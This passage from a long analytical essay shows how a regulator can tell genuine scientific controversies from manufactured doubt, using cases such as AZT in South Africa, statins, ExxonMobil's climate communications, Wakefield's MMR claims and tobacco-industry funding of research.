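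The live-argument test gives the right answer here, but the aide could have applied it only by asking physicists, preferably including some who had nothing to gain from LIGO. The case also shows why "counterfeit" is a risky word. Weinel uses it almost interchangeably with "manufactured", but nothing in his account suggests that Weber doubted his own calculations. Weber seems to have been a sincere dissenter who had lost the argument.

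### Mbeki and AZT

In 1994 researchers reported that the drug AZT cut the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby by about half, and later trials confirmed that it worked. In late 1998 South Africa was about to open pilot sites for the treatment in every province when the government shelved them, saying the money would be better spent on education and information. Citizens could debate that as a decision about priorities.

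A year later Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason. He told the second chamber of parliament that a large scientific literature alleged that AZT was dangerously toxic, and he urged members to read it on the internet. The dispute lasted until 2003, when the courts forced the government to provide the drug. Weinel estimates that a national programme from 1999 could have prevented 105,000 infections in babies over three years. The figure is rough, as he says, because it assumes that 70,000 babies were infected each year and that the drug would have halved that number nationwide.

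Weinel classes the controversy as counterfeit because Mbeki lacked expertise. He had no training in pharmacology or any related subject. His interest began with a manuscript by Anthony Brink, a lawyer who had collected quotations about AZT's toxicity and left out its benefits. Mbeki apparently also read websites by people who deny that HIV causes AIDS. He consulted a few scientists briefly and stayed in touch only with those who agreed that AZT was too toxic. According to Weinel, someone who reads papers without talking to specialists can't tell which papers the specialists consider worthless.

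The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has more confidence in the internet. Cormick and Edelsztein's *Scratching where it doesn't itch* describes her influential position that ordinary people with internet access can assess experts on settled scientific questions. The two views are compatible if the reader uses the internet to find out who the specialists are and what they jointly conclude. Mbeki, by contrast, invited legislators to judge the toxicology for themselves.

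### Is one failure enough?

Mbeki's ignorance of pharmacology is a weak reason to dismiss the controversy. If he had repeated a warning that half the world's HIV specialists supported, he would have been just as unqualified, but the controversy would have been genuine. Politicians, journalists and patients often pass on other people's doubts, so it makes more sense to test the expertise of the people who developed the argument. That test would make it harder to exclude HIV denial for lack of expertise, because Peter Duesberg, its best-known scientific advocate, is a molecular biologist.

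The stronger case against Mbeki comes from what specialists had found. Weinel searched for peer-reviewed papers whose authors clearly concluded that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits and found one, published in November 1999, after the speech. None of the scientific papers Brink cited against giving AZT to mothers and babies reached that conclusion.

Lack of research is an equally poor reason to dismiss a warning about a new danger. A factory worker who notices her colleagues falling ill may be the first to suspect a chemical, before anybody has studied it, and her company may be the only organization able to study it. Under a strict reading of the test, a company that avoided research, as British American Tobacco's lawyers advised, could discredit a warning by never investigating it.

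Failing the live-argument test should count for more, since it means people who know the subject have considered the claim and rejected it. But experts can be wrong together, as many geologists were about continental drift. Failing on continuity can be decisive in an extreme case, such as a claim about the Illuminati, which a regulator can dismiss without commissioning a study.

Passing all four tests doesn't prove much either. A rich company can hire real experts, pay them for real research and publicise their objections until the dispute looks active. None of the three disputes Weinel studies in detail involves a wealthy industry manufacturing doubt, and he admits that he chose extreme cases and judged them in hindsight. A regulator would do better to treat each failed test as evidence and give more weight to the state of the argument than to the credentials of whoever raised it.

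### Statins

The dispute over statins, which lower cholesterol, is a harder case because there are qualified people on both sides. *Genuine versus bogus scientific controversies* (Martini and Andreoletti, 2021) uses it to illustrate a method like Weinel's. The paper derives six criteria from research on expertise and applies them directly to scientific reports. The criteria rely mostly on the social structure of science, which suits outsiders because a journalist can find out who published a claim and who answered it more easily than she can reanalyse a trial. They are less useful for assessing "the statin controversy" as a whole, because the name covers several disputes.

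Hardly anyone with relevant expertise disputes that statins prevent heart disease in people at high risk. In *Statins evidence*, a BMJ editorial, Krumholz (2016) writes that the trials have a remarkable record of showing benefit and that the side effects are mostly uncommon and minor. According to a review in *The Lancet*, reported by the medical news site the limbic, giving 10,000 people an effective dose for five years would prevent major events such as heart attacks in 1,000 of them if they already had vascular disease, or in 500 if they were only at increased risk. It would also cause 50 to 100 new cases of diabetes, up to 100 cases of symptoms such as muscle pain, and a handful of strokes and serious muscle disorders.

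The benefit shrinks as a person's risk falls. If a statin cuts risk by the same proportion for everyone, somebody with a quarter of the risk gets a quarter of the benefit, so the 500 becomes 125. The side effects may stay about as common. Muscle pain is much less serious than a heart attack, but a patient's decision depends partly on how she weighs one against the other.

The public argument about statins grew out of claims about people at lower risk. In October 2013 the BMJ published two articles that readers took as critical of statins. One suggested that side effects might outweigh the benefits for patients at low and intermediate risk. According to *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins*, the side-effect rates came from observational studies in which patients knew what they were taking, so some may have blamed the drug for ordinary aches. Soon afterwards the body that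 writes England's health service guidelines proposed lowering the threshold for offering statins from a 20% to a 10% risk of heart disease over ten years. By March 2014 most national media in Britain were covering a controversy about statins in general. The scientist who led the main pooled analysis of statin trials called for the BMJ to retract both articles, but an independent panel concluded that the journal had handled them properly.

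Weinel's live-argument test therefore gives different answers for different claims. The claim that statins don't work fails the test, but the claim that they aren't worth taking for healthy people at modest risk seems to pass. *Is statin-modified reduction in lipids the most important preventive therapy* (Hobbs, Banach and colleagues, 2016) is a published debate in which qualified people were still arguing about the drugs' place in medicine after more than a million patient-years of trial data. A campaigner who cited that debate to scare heart patients into stopping their tablets would be exaggerating a real doubt.

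### Measuring agreement

Applying the live-argument test to a large field requires measuring agreement among its experts. According to the historian Naomi Oreskes, cited in *Who Speaks for Science?*, a consensus makes a claim more credible if it is among experts, their expertise is relevant to the claim, and their community is diverse enough for members to correct one another's biases.

Researchers commonly measure agreement by reviewing the literature or surveying experts. A literature review can count the papers that support or reject a claim or, better, weigh them by quality. Counting works badly where specialists don't publish their objections, as in Weber's case, or where a company has paid for many of the papers. Surveys can capture unpublished opinion, but the result depends on whom researchers ask. In the Lyme dispute, a survey of the specialists who write the guidelines would probably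 show near agreement, while a survey of doctors who treat patients with lasting symptoms might not.

A government or professional body can instead appoint a panel to write an assessment report, as the IPCC does for climate science. Panel members can examine the quality of the evidence and explain their remaining disagreements, which polls and counts don't do well. This takes time, and the choice of members matters a great deal. In 2016 the US Congress created a working group on tick-borne diseases with seven voting members from the public and seven from government agencies. Elliott supports such groups but warns that whoever picks the members can make a group more or less receptive to the dissenting view.

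Since each method has its own weakness, agreement among all three is better evidence than the result of any one. It can still mislead if the same interest has influenced all three.

### Manufactured and premature consensus

That seems to have happened with opioids. Doctors had good reason to worry that many patients were in untreated pain, and the "fifth vital sign" campaign won the support of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former US soldiers, and the Joint Commission, a health care regulatory organisation. De Melo-Martín recounts that drug manufacturers influenced the guidelines and funded publications and talks by doctors that encouraged wider opioid use.

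A regulator who measured agreement at the time could therefore have been measuring company influence in the literature, in the opinions of doctors who had attended the talks, and in the official advice. A doctor who objected would have looked like a crank. Counting more endorsements would not have helped, since many may have come from the same source. She could have learned more by picking one claim, such as that patients rarely become addicted, and checking which studies supported it and whether they covered long-term use for pain other than cancer pain.

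Elliott notes that some scholars of environmental policy use "manufactured consensus" to mean claiming a scientific consensus when reasonable opposing views exist. This definition doesn't require intent, so it covers honest haste as well as company strategy. His example of haste is early reporting on the origin of COVID-19. Some commentators say journalists were so keen to report a consensus that they missed its weaknesses and the scientists who disagreed. He suspects the journalists were partly reacting to earlier criticism for giving climate sceptics too much room.

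Splitting the statement into separate claims would have helped them. Evidence that nobody built the virus as a weapon does not rule out a laboratory accident involving a natural virus, and the two are easy to confuse in a story about "the origin."

Complaints about false consensus also need checking. *Unresolved COVID controversies* (2022) lists early treatment, prevention without drugs and vaccination among the disputed subjects, and condemns censorship and dogma as foreign to true science. But a view can be shut out of the discussion without having evidence behind it. Anyone whose claim has failed on the evidence can call the consensus fake, just as a company can call the science unsettled.

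### Young fields

In a young field, most questions will be judged "unsettled". Experts have had little time to reject anything, so almost any competent claim passes the live-argument test. There is also less established theory for a claim to contradict. Because people arrive from neighbouring subjects, it is hard to say whose agreement counts. Forecasts of AI's dangers have this problem, and experts disagree about them.

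Track records also help less than usual. The philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that outsiders could judge experts by their past predictions, since people who can't follow a theory can often see whether its predictions came true. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* illustrates a limit with a car mechanic. If your new brake pads work, you know he can fit them, but not whether you needed them. Similarly, an engineer's successful system is better evidence that she can build it than that she can forecast the harm it will do in ten years. If the forecast concerns a rare or distant event, nobody can check it yet.

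A regulator in this position can't accuse anyone of exaggerating doubt just for calling a forecast uncertain. She can object to anyone who claims to know that disaster is coming or that there is nothing to worry about. She can also settle narrower questions, such as what researchers observed in a particular test or whether an accident happened. Anyone who disputes those findings without a reason is exaggerating doubt, even though the field is young.

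The result should be a dated list of individual claims that shows which ones researchers have established, which they still dispute and which nobody has studied, with disagreements about cost and acceptable risk listed separately. The unstudied claims deserve a second look, because the people who say nobody knows the answer are sometimes the only ones who could have studied the question.

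## Comparing what an actor says in different venues

Once a regulator has a dated list of claims, she can check what one actor says about each claim in different venues. A venue is the place and audience of a statement, such as a journal, an internal memo, an advertisement or a hearing. Suppose a company's chemists report in a journal that its solvent damages the liver, while the company tells customers in advertisements that nobody knows whether it does. A company that was sincerely unsure should express about the same uncertainty in its papers and its advertisements.

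A reader can notice the difference by asking whether an honest speaker could have made both statements, without judging the toxicology. The comparison can also expose a campaign like the tobacco industry's, which raised doubt without denying anything, because the reader compares how much doubt the actor expresses in each venue.

### ExxonMobil's papers and advertisements

The most detailed comparison of this kind concerns the oil company ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999. In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that Exxon staff had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. The company accused the journalists of quoting selectively and invited people to read all the documents. Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes, both then at Harvard, did so.

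Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, analysed 187 documents, including "advertorials" (paid advertisements in the style of an editorial) from *The New York Times*. ExxonMobil had released 22 of the 32 internal documents and listed 69 of the 72 peer-reviewed publications, so its critics had not chosen most of the documents in these two groups.

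In each document they marked passages about whether global warming is real and human-caused. A passage counted as acknowledgement if the writer said so outright, cited a scientific consensus, or simply assumed that emissions cause warming. It counted as doubt if the writer called either the warming or the human contribution uncertain. Since doubt could be fair in the early years, they excused doubt about the warming up to 1990 and doubt about its human cause up to 1995, the years when the IPCC first reached each conclusion.

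| Venue | Documents | With a position | Acknowledgement only | Doubt only, not excused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) | 1 (2%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) | at most 1 (5%) |
| Other publications, such as speeches | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) | 6 (17%) |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) | 21 (81%) |

The remaining documents that took a position either mixed acknowledgment with doubt or expressed only doubt that was reasonable when they were written. Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public.

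The 80% for internal documents depends heavily on excusing early doubt, because all but two of them predate the IPCC's 1990 report. If early doubt is counted, 11 of the 18 mix acknowledgement with doubt, four express only doubt and three only acknowledgement. In a 1982 briefing, for example, Exxon staff wrote that there was "no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming" and that nobody was likely to detect a trend before 1995. They also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.3 to 3.1°C. They accepted that carbon dioxide would cause warming but doubted that the warming was visible yet, which was a reasonable position in 1982.

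The 83% for papers has a different weakness. A researcher who wrote about storing carbon dioxide in the ocean could count as acknowledging human-caused warming just by assuming it, even if he doubted that people had caused the warming seen so far.

Single pairs of statements are therefore better evidence than the percentages. In 1995 Mobil helped write an internal primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group. The primer found the contrarians' arguments against the standard account of greenhouse warming unconvincing. In 1997 Mobil told readers of *The New York Times* that "we still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play". The same company had addressed the same claim both times, and the evidence had not weakened in between.

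The advertorials also never mentioned the risk that climate policy would leave fossil fuel reserves unsaleable, which company authors discussed in 24 of the other documents.

### The company's critique

ExxonMobil hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University, to review the study, and filed her critique in a Texas court in 2018. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, she objected that the investigators had coded the documents themselves, even though Oreskes had said on Twitter in 2015 that of course Exxon had misled the public. She also objected that they had treated two separate companies as one, and that analyzing texts can't show how they affected readers.

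InsideClimate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research* (2020) reports that Vijay Swarup, the company's vice president for research, complained to the journal that had published the study. He objected that Supran and Oreskes had contrasted Mobil's advertorials with Exxon's internal documents, and that the activist group Greenpeace had picked the advertorials.

Supran and Oreskes tested the objection about the sample in a 2020 addendum, searching the newspaper's archive and examining 1,448 advertisements. Of the 39 advertorials from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt, compared with 81% in the original sample. Supran and Oreskes say this strengthens their conclusion, but the lower share means the original sample had slightly exaggerated the contrast.

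The objection about separate companies is partly right. Sixteen of those 28 advertorials appeared before 2000, and they were overwhelmingly Mobil's, so comparing them with Exxon's memos proves little about either company. But 12 of the 16 advertorials that the merged company ran from 2000 to 2004 also expressed doubt, while its scientists kept publishing papers that accepted human-caused warming. Mobil also had its own information about warming. In their *Reply to Comment* (2020), Supran and Oreskes quote a 1983 Mobil status report, which put the likely warming from doubled carbon dioxide at 1.7 to 3.3°C if the theories of the time were right. The report noted considerable uncertainty and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

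In their reply, Supran and Oreskes have no good answer to Neuendorf's point about the coders. They object that the company paid her, that no journal had reviewed her paper and that Swarup didn't disclose the payment. (Neuendorf did disclose it at the start of her paper, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*.) She could be paid and still be right that a coder who has already announced a conclusion shouldn't do the coding.

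Other facts make this flaw less serious. Supran and Oreskes published the quotations behind every code, so anybody can redo the work, and they say ExxonMobil has never disputed a single one. In *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications*, Supran and Oreskes (2021) also used software to compare the vocabulary of 180 company documents, and found that the company had overemphasised some terms in public and avoided others. The researchers' expectations don't affect how software counts words, although word counts are a crude measure of doubt.

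Neuendorf is also right about effects on readers. Showing that a misleading message actually misled anybody takes an experiment, like the randomised trials of industry messages.

### The company's own projections

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (*Science*, 2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared ExxonMobil's private and academic forecasts, made between 1977 and 2003, with the temperatures that followed. According to CNN's *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s*, they went through more than 100 reports and found projections in 12 documents.

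Between 63% and 83% of the projections proved accurate. On average, the company's scientists forecast 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, in line with academic and government forecasts. In a conference abstract on the same work, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) add that the company's scientists correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would first be detectable.

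Company leaders meanwhile disparaged such forecasts. Lee Raymond, then chief executive, told an audience in 2001 that he would distrust a 100-year climate forecast when nobody could forecast next week's weather. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2013 that the models were "not competent".

The projections turned out to be accurate, but an executive who distrusted them in 1985 may have been sincere, because nobody could have known then which forecasts would come true. By 2013 he could have checked them against three decades of measurements. The projections also agreed with outside scientists' work, so the company's researchers evidently had no private results that gave their managers a special reason for doubt.

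In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), Supran accuses the company of "feigning ignorance" about when warming would be measurable. Exxon's projections show that it had a good estimate. To show that Exxon feigned ignorance, he would also need to show that the people behind its public statements had seen the estimate and believed it.

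### Wakefield's paper and press conference

An actor can also sound more alarmed in public than in a journal. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a gastroenterologist at the Royal Free Hospital in London, and several colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* describing 12 children with bowel inflammation and developmental disorders, mostly autism. Parents of eight said their child's behaviour had changed within two weeks of the MMR (measles, mumps and rubella) vaccine. The researchers wrote that they "did not prove an association" between the vaccine and the condition, and that further studies were under way.

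Wakefield went further at a press conference and in a video that the hospital released to broadcasters. He suggested that MMR might cause autism and that three separate vaccines would be safer. According to Weinel, Wakefield acknowledged that nobody had proved a causal link and that his co-researchers would probably disagree with him, but he raised doubts about the vaccine's safety three times in the video interview.

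He didn't strictly contradict the paper, because an unproven link may still exist. But in public he gave parents a reason to refuse the combined vaccine, which nothing in the paper did. Following his advice carried a risk too, since a child can catch the diseases while waiting for separate injections.

Weinel concludes that Wakefield's public claims were speculation and that the British government was right not to change its vaccination policy. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show that Wakefield disbelieved what he told the public. The caution in the paper may have come from his co-authors and the alarm from him. To find out, somebody would have to look at what he alone told other specialists at the time. (*The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, for reasons that nobody could have discovered by comparing the two accounts.)

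### Making the comparison

ExxonMobil's critics and defenders would have had less to argue about if the coders had followed a stricter procedure. Its steps are these:

1. **Fix the claim.** Write one sentence that could be true or false, such as "people have caused most of the warming since 1950". "Climate change is uncertain" is too vague, because someone can accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet and doubt a forecast of rainfall.
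2. **Collect statements by date and venue.** Decide what to include before reading anything, and keep the statements that count against your suspicion. ExxonMobil once tried to rebut the study with a handful of sentences from two advertorials. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, answered that both were already among the 187 documents.
3. **Code them blind.** Have somebody else remove names, dates and venues, mix in statements by other actors, and give the passages to people who don't know what you suspect. They mark each one as accepting the claim, doubting it, both or neither. Style will sometimes give an advertisement away, but the coders still won't know which answer you want.
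4. **Have a second coder.** Two people should code at least a sample independently.
5. **Compare like with like.** Put the dates back and compare statements about the same claim, by the same actor, from about the same time.

Supran and Oreskes followed several of these steps. One of them coded everything, and both independently coded a random 36 documents. They agreed on the overall position of 89% of these. Chance can inflate that percentage, because two people who both label nearly everything "acknowledge" will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Theirs was 0.85, which means they disagreed 15% as often as chance would predict. High agreement shows that the coding rules were clear, but not that the coders were neutral, because two people with the same bias will also agree.

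The last step is the easiest to get wrong. Of the 20 internal documents that take a position, only four date from 1989 to 2004, when the original advertorials ran. Comparing the internal documents with the advertorials therefore mostly means comparing the early 1980s with the late 1990s, and the science changed a great deal in between. Comparing advertorials with papers from the same years avoids this problem.

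A journalist with one afternoon can do a smaller version. She can choose one claim, find ten statements about it, paste them into a document without names, and ask a colleague to sort them before she reveals who made each one.

### Innocent explanations

People say different things in different places for ordinary reasons, and the regulator should check for those before she treats a difference as a sign of manufactured doubt. Supran and Oreskes studied only one company, so she can't tell from their percentages how often an innocent actor would show a similar gap.

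An actor's statements may differ because it changed its mind. If so, it should express one view before some date and the other after it, and there should be new evidence that could explain the change. ExxonMobil's statements don't fit this pattern. Before 1997, most of the documents that took a position accepted human-caused warming at least partly. Nine advertorials expressing doubt then appeared in 1997 alone, although the evidence for human-caused warming had been getting stronger. The company also expressed both views at the same time. In 2004 its scientists published papers about the warming effect of emissions while it ran advertorials about the "debate over climate change".

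After 2004 the advertorials moved towards acceptance, but 14 of the 15 that acknowledged human-caused warming did so only by implication, usually while discussing how to cut emissions. None mentioned that the company had changed its position, though a person who has honestly changed her mind can usually say when and why.

A company's papers and advertisements may also conflict because the scientists who write the papers disagree with the managers who approve the advertisements, even if everyone says what he believes. The regulator should find out who approved each statement and what that person had been told. Exxon's top managers had certainly heard from their scientists, because James Black showed the management committee a graph of projected warming in 1978. A chief executive may still disagree with his experts, but the honest course is then to speak for himself or admit the disagreement.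 Raymond said in 2002 that "we in ExxonMobil do not believe" anyone had demonstrated a link between fossil fuels and warming. A year earlier the company's principal climate scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, had helped to write an IPCC report that attributed most of the previous 50 years' warming to people.

Statements for the general public also have to be simpler than papers, so writers drop details and caveats first and keep the main finding. To identify that finding, the regulator can ask a neutral specialist which one sentence of the paper she would keep. Mobil's advertorials instead kept the caveats and dropped the finding. Simplification can't explain Wakefield's public advice about separate vaccines either, because his paper never made that recommendation.

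Legal caution is harder to rule out as a reason for such differences, and the best example comes from ExxonMobil. In 2017, San Mateo County in California sued energy companies over climate change, alleging a 93% chance of a devastating flood before 2050. ExxonMobil's lawyers found that the county had told investors in 2014 and 2016 that it couldn't predict whether sea-level rise or flooding from a major storm would occur. They accused the county of bad faith, Legal Newsline reports.

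The contradiction is real, but lawyers write warnings to investors defensively and lawsuits aggressively, so neither document is good evidence of what the county's engineers believed. The regulator could check whether other counties used the same wording in their bond offerings. If they did, it was probably boilerplate. She could also look at what the county did. If it was paying for sea walls in 2015, somebody there expected floods. Caution can explain why a company says nothing or speaks vaguely about a danger, but not why it buys newspaper space to question whether the danger exists.

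### When there are no internal documents

The earliest Exxon memos in the study date from 1977, and the public first read them in 2015. As with the tobacco papers, a regulator usually has to wait for a lawsuit or a leak to see such documents. Leaked documents need careful reading, since the person who chose them may have left out the ones that helped the company.

Public sources are often enough for this comparison. The sharpest contrast in the ExxonMobil study was between papers and advertorials, and anyone could have read both at the time. Hardly anyone did, because a paper might have had tens or hundreds of readers while the newspapers reached millions. ExxonMobil's lawyers likewise needed only public filings to make their case against San Mateo County. Useful sources include journals, conference talks, patents, bond offerings, reports to shareholders, and testimony to a legislature. For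 example, one could compare an AI company's research papers with its statements to legislators.

If an actor never publishes research, the regulator has only its public relations to examine. She can compare its statements with the dated list of what scientists had established. This can show that a statement was misleading, but not whether the speaker knew. She can get closer to an answer by finding out what information the actor had access to. Mobil's charitable foundation budgeted $25,000 a year in the early 1990s for ocean and climate research at Columbia University, and an internal proposal listed direct contact with leading experts among the benefits. The proposal was private, but Mobil mentioned its support for the Columbia work in a 1997 advertorial, so a reader that year could have known that the company had good scientific advice.

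She can also ask the company whether its own scientists agree with its public position, and whether those who disagree are free to publish. A refusal to answer proves nothing by itself, since companies have many reasons to keep research private.

Comparing venues is unfair in one respect. Exxon's scientists published dozens of papers, and those papers made the company's advertisements look so bad. A rival that did no climate research, or forbade its staff to publish any, could have run the same advertisements without contradicting itself. If regulators punished only contradictions, companies would learn to stop their scientists from publishing.

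## Tracing money and interests

A company can avoid contradicting itself by paying someone else to speak. If an outside toxicologist tells a hearing that nobody knows whether a solvent is harmful, comparing his testimony with the company's papers won't reveal much, because he didn't write them. The regulator has to find out who pays him and decide how much that should count against his testimony.

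### Finding the ties

Most ties leave some public trace, though each kind has its own way of escaping notice.

| Tie | Where to look | Why it may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Funding statement and acknowledgements | The money came through a foundation, trade association or law firm |
| Employment | Staff pages, CVs, addresses on papers | The person has left, or takes the job later |
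| Shares or options | Conflict-of-interest statements, company filings | Small holdings and private companies seldom appear in public records |
| Consultancy or paid testimony | Court records, hearing transcripts, declarations in the person's other papers | The journal asked only about the paper in hand |
| Donations to a think tank | Annual reports, the donors' own lists of grants | Many think tanks keep donors' names private |
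| Ghost-writing or hidden control | Usually only internal documents | Nothing in the publication mentions it |

*Use of supporting evidence by health and industry organisations* describes how researchers in New Zealand looked for links to tobacco companies across a whole dispute. They checked the funding statements, acknowledgements and conflict declarations in the publications that organisations had cited in a consultation on e-cigarettes. A regulator's staff could do the same, but this method finds only what authors chose to declare.

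She should also ask what the funder did in the study. A university team that keeps its data and publishes whatever it finds is less tied to its funder than a contractor whose client approves the draft. Papers often leave out the funder's role. Many medical journals now require authors to describe the funder's role in designing, conducting and publishing a study, but TranspariMED (2017) reports that journals often don't enforce the rule.

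### Where disclosure fails

In 1981 the Japanese researcher Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer. Tobacco companies argued that such studies misclassified some people who had smoked as non-smokers, and they paid for a study of Japanese couples to support the argument. According to *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, Bero's history of the industry's work on second-hand smoke, Japanese investigators put their names to the research, while a law firm that represented the companies managed the project and an industry scientist supervised it.

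The study appeared in 1995 under the sole name of Peter Lee, a statistician who consulted for the industry. It truthfully acknowledged "financial support from several companies of the tobacco industry" but did not mention the law firm. One of the Japanese investigators, E. Yano, didn't know that Lee had published it. Yano still had the original data, and he later reported that Lee had left out results that went against the misclassification argument. The conclusion changed when the full data were used. Other scientists did not learn this for ten years.

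Speakers sometimes hide their ties to industry. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 and hired the Swedish professor Ragnar Rylander to coordinate its research. In 2004 a commission at the University of Geneva concluded that he had acted as a sponsored agent of the industry, not an independent researcher, when he testified as an expert and organised conferences. In other cases a company writes the text and has someone else publish it. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) shows that the company wrote two reports that the International Advertising Association published in the 1980s with a marketing professor as editor. The US tobacco industry's lobby group then helped arrange for the professor to present them to Congress.

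Think tanks can do the same job for a policy. In the 1990s British American Tobacco wanted European officials to adopt risk assessment rules that would make smoking bans harder to justify. Its advisers recommended a front group, since few officials would listen to a campaign with known tobacco links. According to a panel in Bero's chapter, the company approached the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, which lobbied on its behalf and helped recruit oil, chemical and drug companies.

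A disclosure can also be accurate but misleading. In *Science for Sale*, Michaels (2020) describes consulting firms that specialise in defending products. Their papers often state that an author testifies for the manufacturer but did this research independently. Michaels thinks the firm almost certainly paid for the research out of the manufacturer's fees. He doesn't prove this for any particular paper, but a regulator can ask the firm who paid.

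Even a full disclosure can get lost when another paper cites the work. The Conversation's *Remove industry bias from clinical trials before it's too late* reports that only 30% of the reviews published by Cochrane, a network that pools medical trials, included information about conflicts of interest in those trials. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* describes a review, paid for by that tobacco-funded foundation, that emphasised the possible benefits of e-cigarettes. The review relied on work funded by several tobacco companies, but readers could discover this only by opening each cited paper.

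### How well funding predicts conclusions

Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero tested in 1998 whether an author's ties predicted what he would conclude about passive smoking. They found 106 review articles on its health effects from 1980 to 1995. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* (1998) gives the counts:

| Authors | Reviews | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful |
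|---|---|---|
| With tobacco industry ties | 31 | 29 (94%) |
| Without such ties | 75 | 10 (13%) |

Authors with ties found no harm about seven times as often as authors without them (94% versus 13%). Three quarters of the articles didn't disclose who had funded them, so readers usually couldn't have learned of the tie from the article.

The news item uses the phrase "88 times more likely", and Bero's chapter has a similar one. Both phrases misstate an odds ratio. Among authors with ties, the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2, or 14.5. Among the others they were 10 to 65, or about 0.15. The first figure is about 94 times the second, and adjusting for things like the reviews' quality and year lowers the ratio to 88. An odds ratio is a legitimate statistic, but when an outcome is as common as it was among authors with ties (94%), the odds ratio is far larger than the ratio of the percentages.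 Repeating "88 times more likely" therefore overstates the result more than tenfold. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477, because only two reviews by authors with ties found harm.

Barnes and Bero found no association between a review's conclusion and its methodological quality. This suggests that a careful reader couldn't have picked out the affiliated reviews by grading their methods. This evidence is weak, though, because the confidence interval for quality runs from below 0.1 to 67.5, wide enough to fit almost any answer.

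Drug research shows a much smaller gap. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pools 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable effectiveness results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 company-funded ones did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Results on side effects were inconclusive.

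The company-funded studies matched the others on most standard measures of quality and did better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results only 0.83 times as often as in the other studies. A hurried reader should therefore look at a sponsored trial's results table before its conclusions.

Other industries fall between these figures or near the tobacco end. Soft drink companies' studies were five times as likely as others to find no link with weight gain, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How Food Companies Bias Health Research*. *Big tobacco's dirty tricks* cites an analysis of 94 publications on e-cigarettes, in which 95.1% of studies without financial conflicts found potential harm, compared with 7.7% of tobacco-funded studies. The gap is very large, though "potential harm" is easy to find, so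 the researchers without conflicts may not all be right.

Drug companies may show a smaller gap partly because many drugs do work and regulators examine the trials. Reviewers also have more freedom than people running trials, because reviewers choose which studies to believe. Industry funding is therefore a stronger warning in some fields than in others.

### Conclusions that would have come out the same anyway

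A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is right on some days, but you can't tell which by reading it. An author who would reach the same conclusion almost regardless of the facts has the same defect, and the counts from Barnes and Bero show how bad it is.

Passive smoking causes disease, yet authors with tobacco ties called it harmless 94% of the time, compared with 13% for authors without ties. Suppose that if it really had been harmless, authors with ties would have said so 98% of the time and authors without ties 90% of the time. Nobody can measure the 98% figure, but it can't exceed 100%. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that passive smoking was harmless should then raise that to only 51% on hearing an author with ties call it harmless, but to about 87% on hearing the same from an author without ties.

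The 94% figure applies to the group, and a particular consultant may have an open mind. The regulator can check whether he has ever reached a conclusion that cost a client money. If he has done so several times, his reassurance deserves more trust than the group's record suggests.

### How money shapes results without fraud

Some sponsored research is fraudulent. A US congressional subcommittee found that researchers had altered and fabricated data in a study of smoking and building ventilation funded by the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three cigarette makers founded in 1988. But sponsors rarely need fraud to get the result they want. Wagner (2005), in *The Perils of Relying on Interested Parties to Evaluate Scientific Quality*, points out that designing a study involves many judgements that outsiders usually can't see, and that a researcher can use these to determine the result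 in advance.

One such judgement is which question to study. The Center spent about $11.2 million between 1989 and 1993 on projects that scientific advisers had reviewed, and 70% of those projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. These studies may all have been excellent, but they filled journals with other explanations for bad indoor air.

What a researcher compares a product with can matter as much. A drug looks better against a weak dose of its rival than against a proper one. The cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds started a study of smoke exposure in 16 US cities that compared workplaces with homes. Barnes, Glantz and Hammond (2007), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke*, object that the published analysis combined workplaces that restricted smoking with workplaces that didn't. This made exposure at work look low compared with exposure at home, and the industry used the result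 to oppose smoking restrictions. Glantz has fought the industry for decades, but anyone with the data can check the objection by separating the two kinds of workplace.

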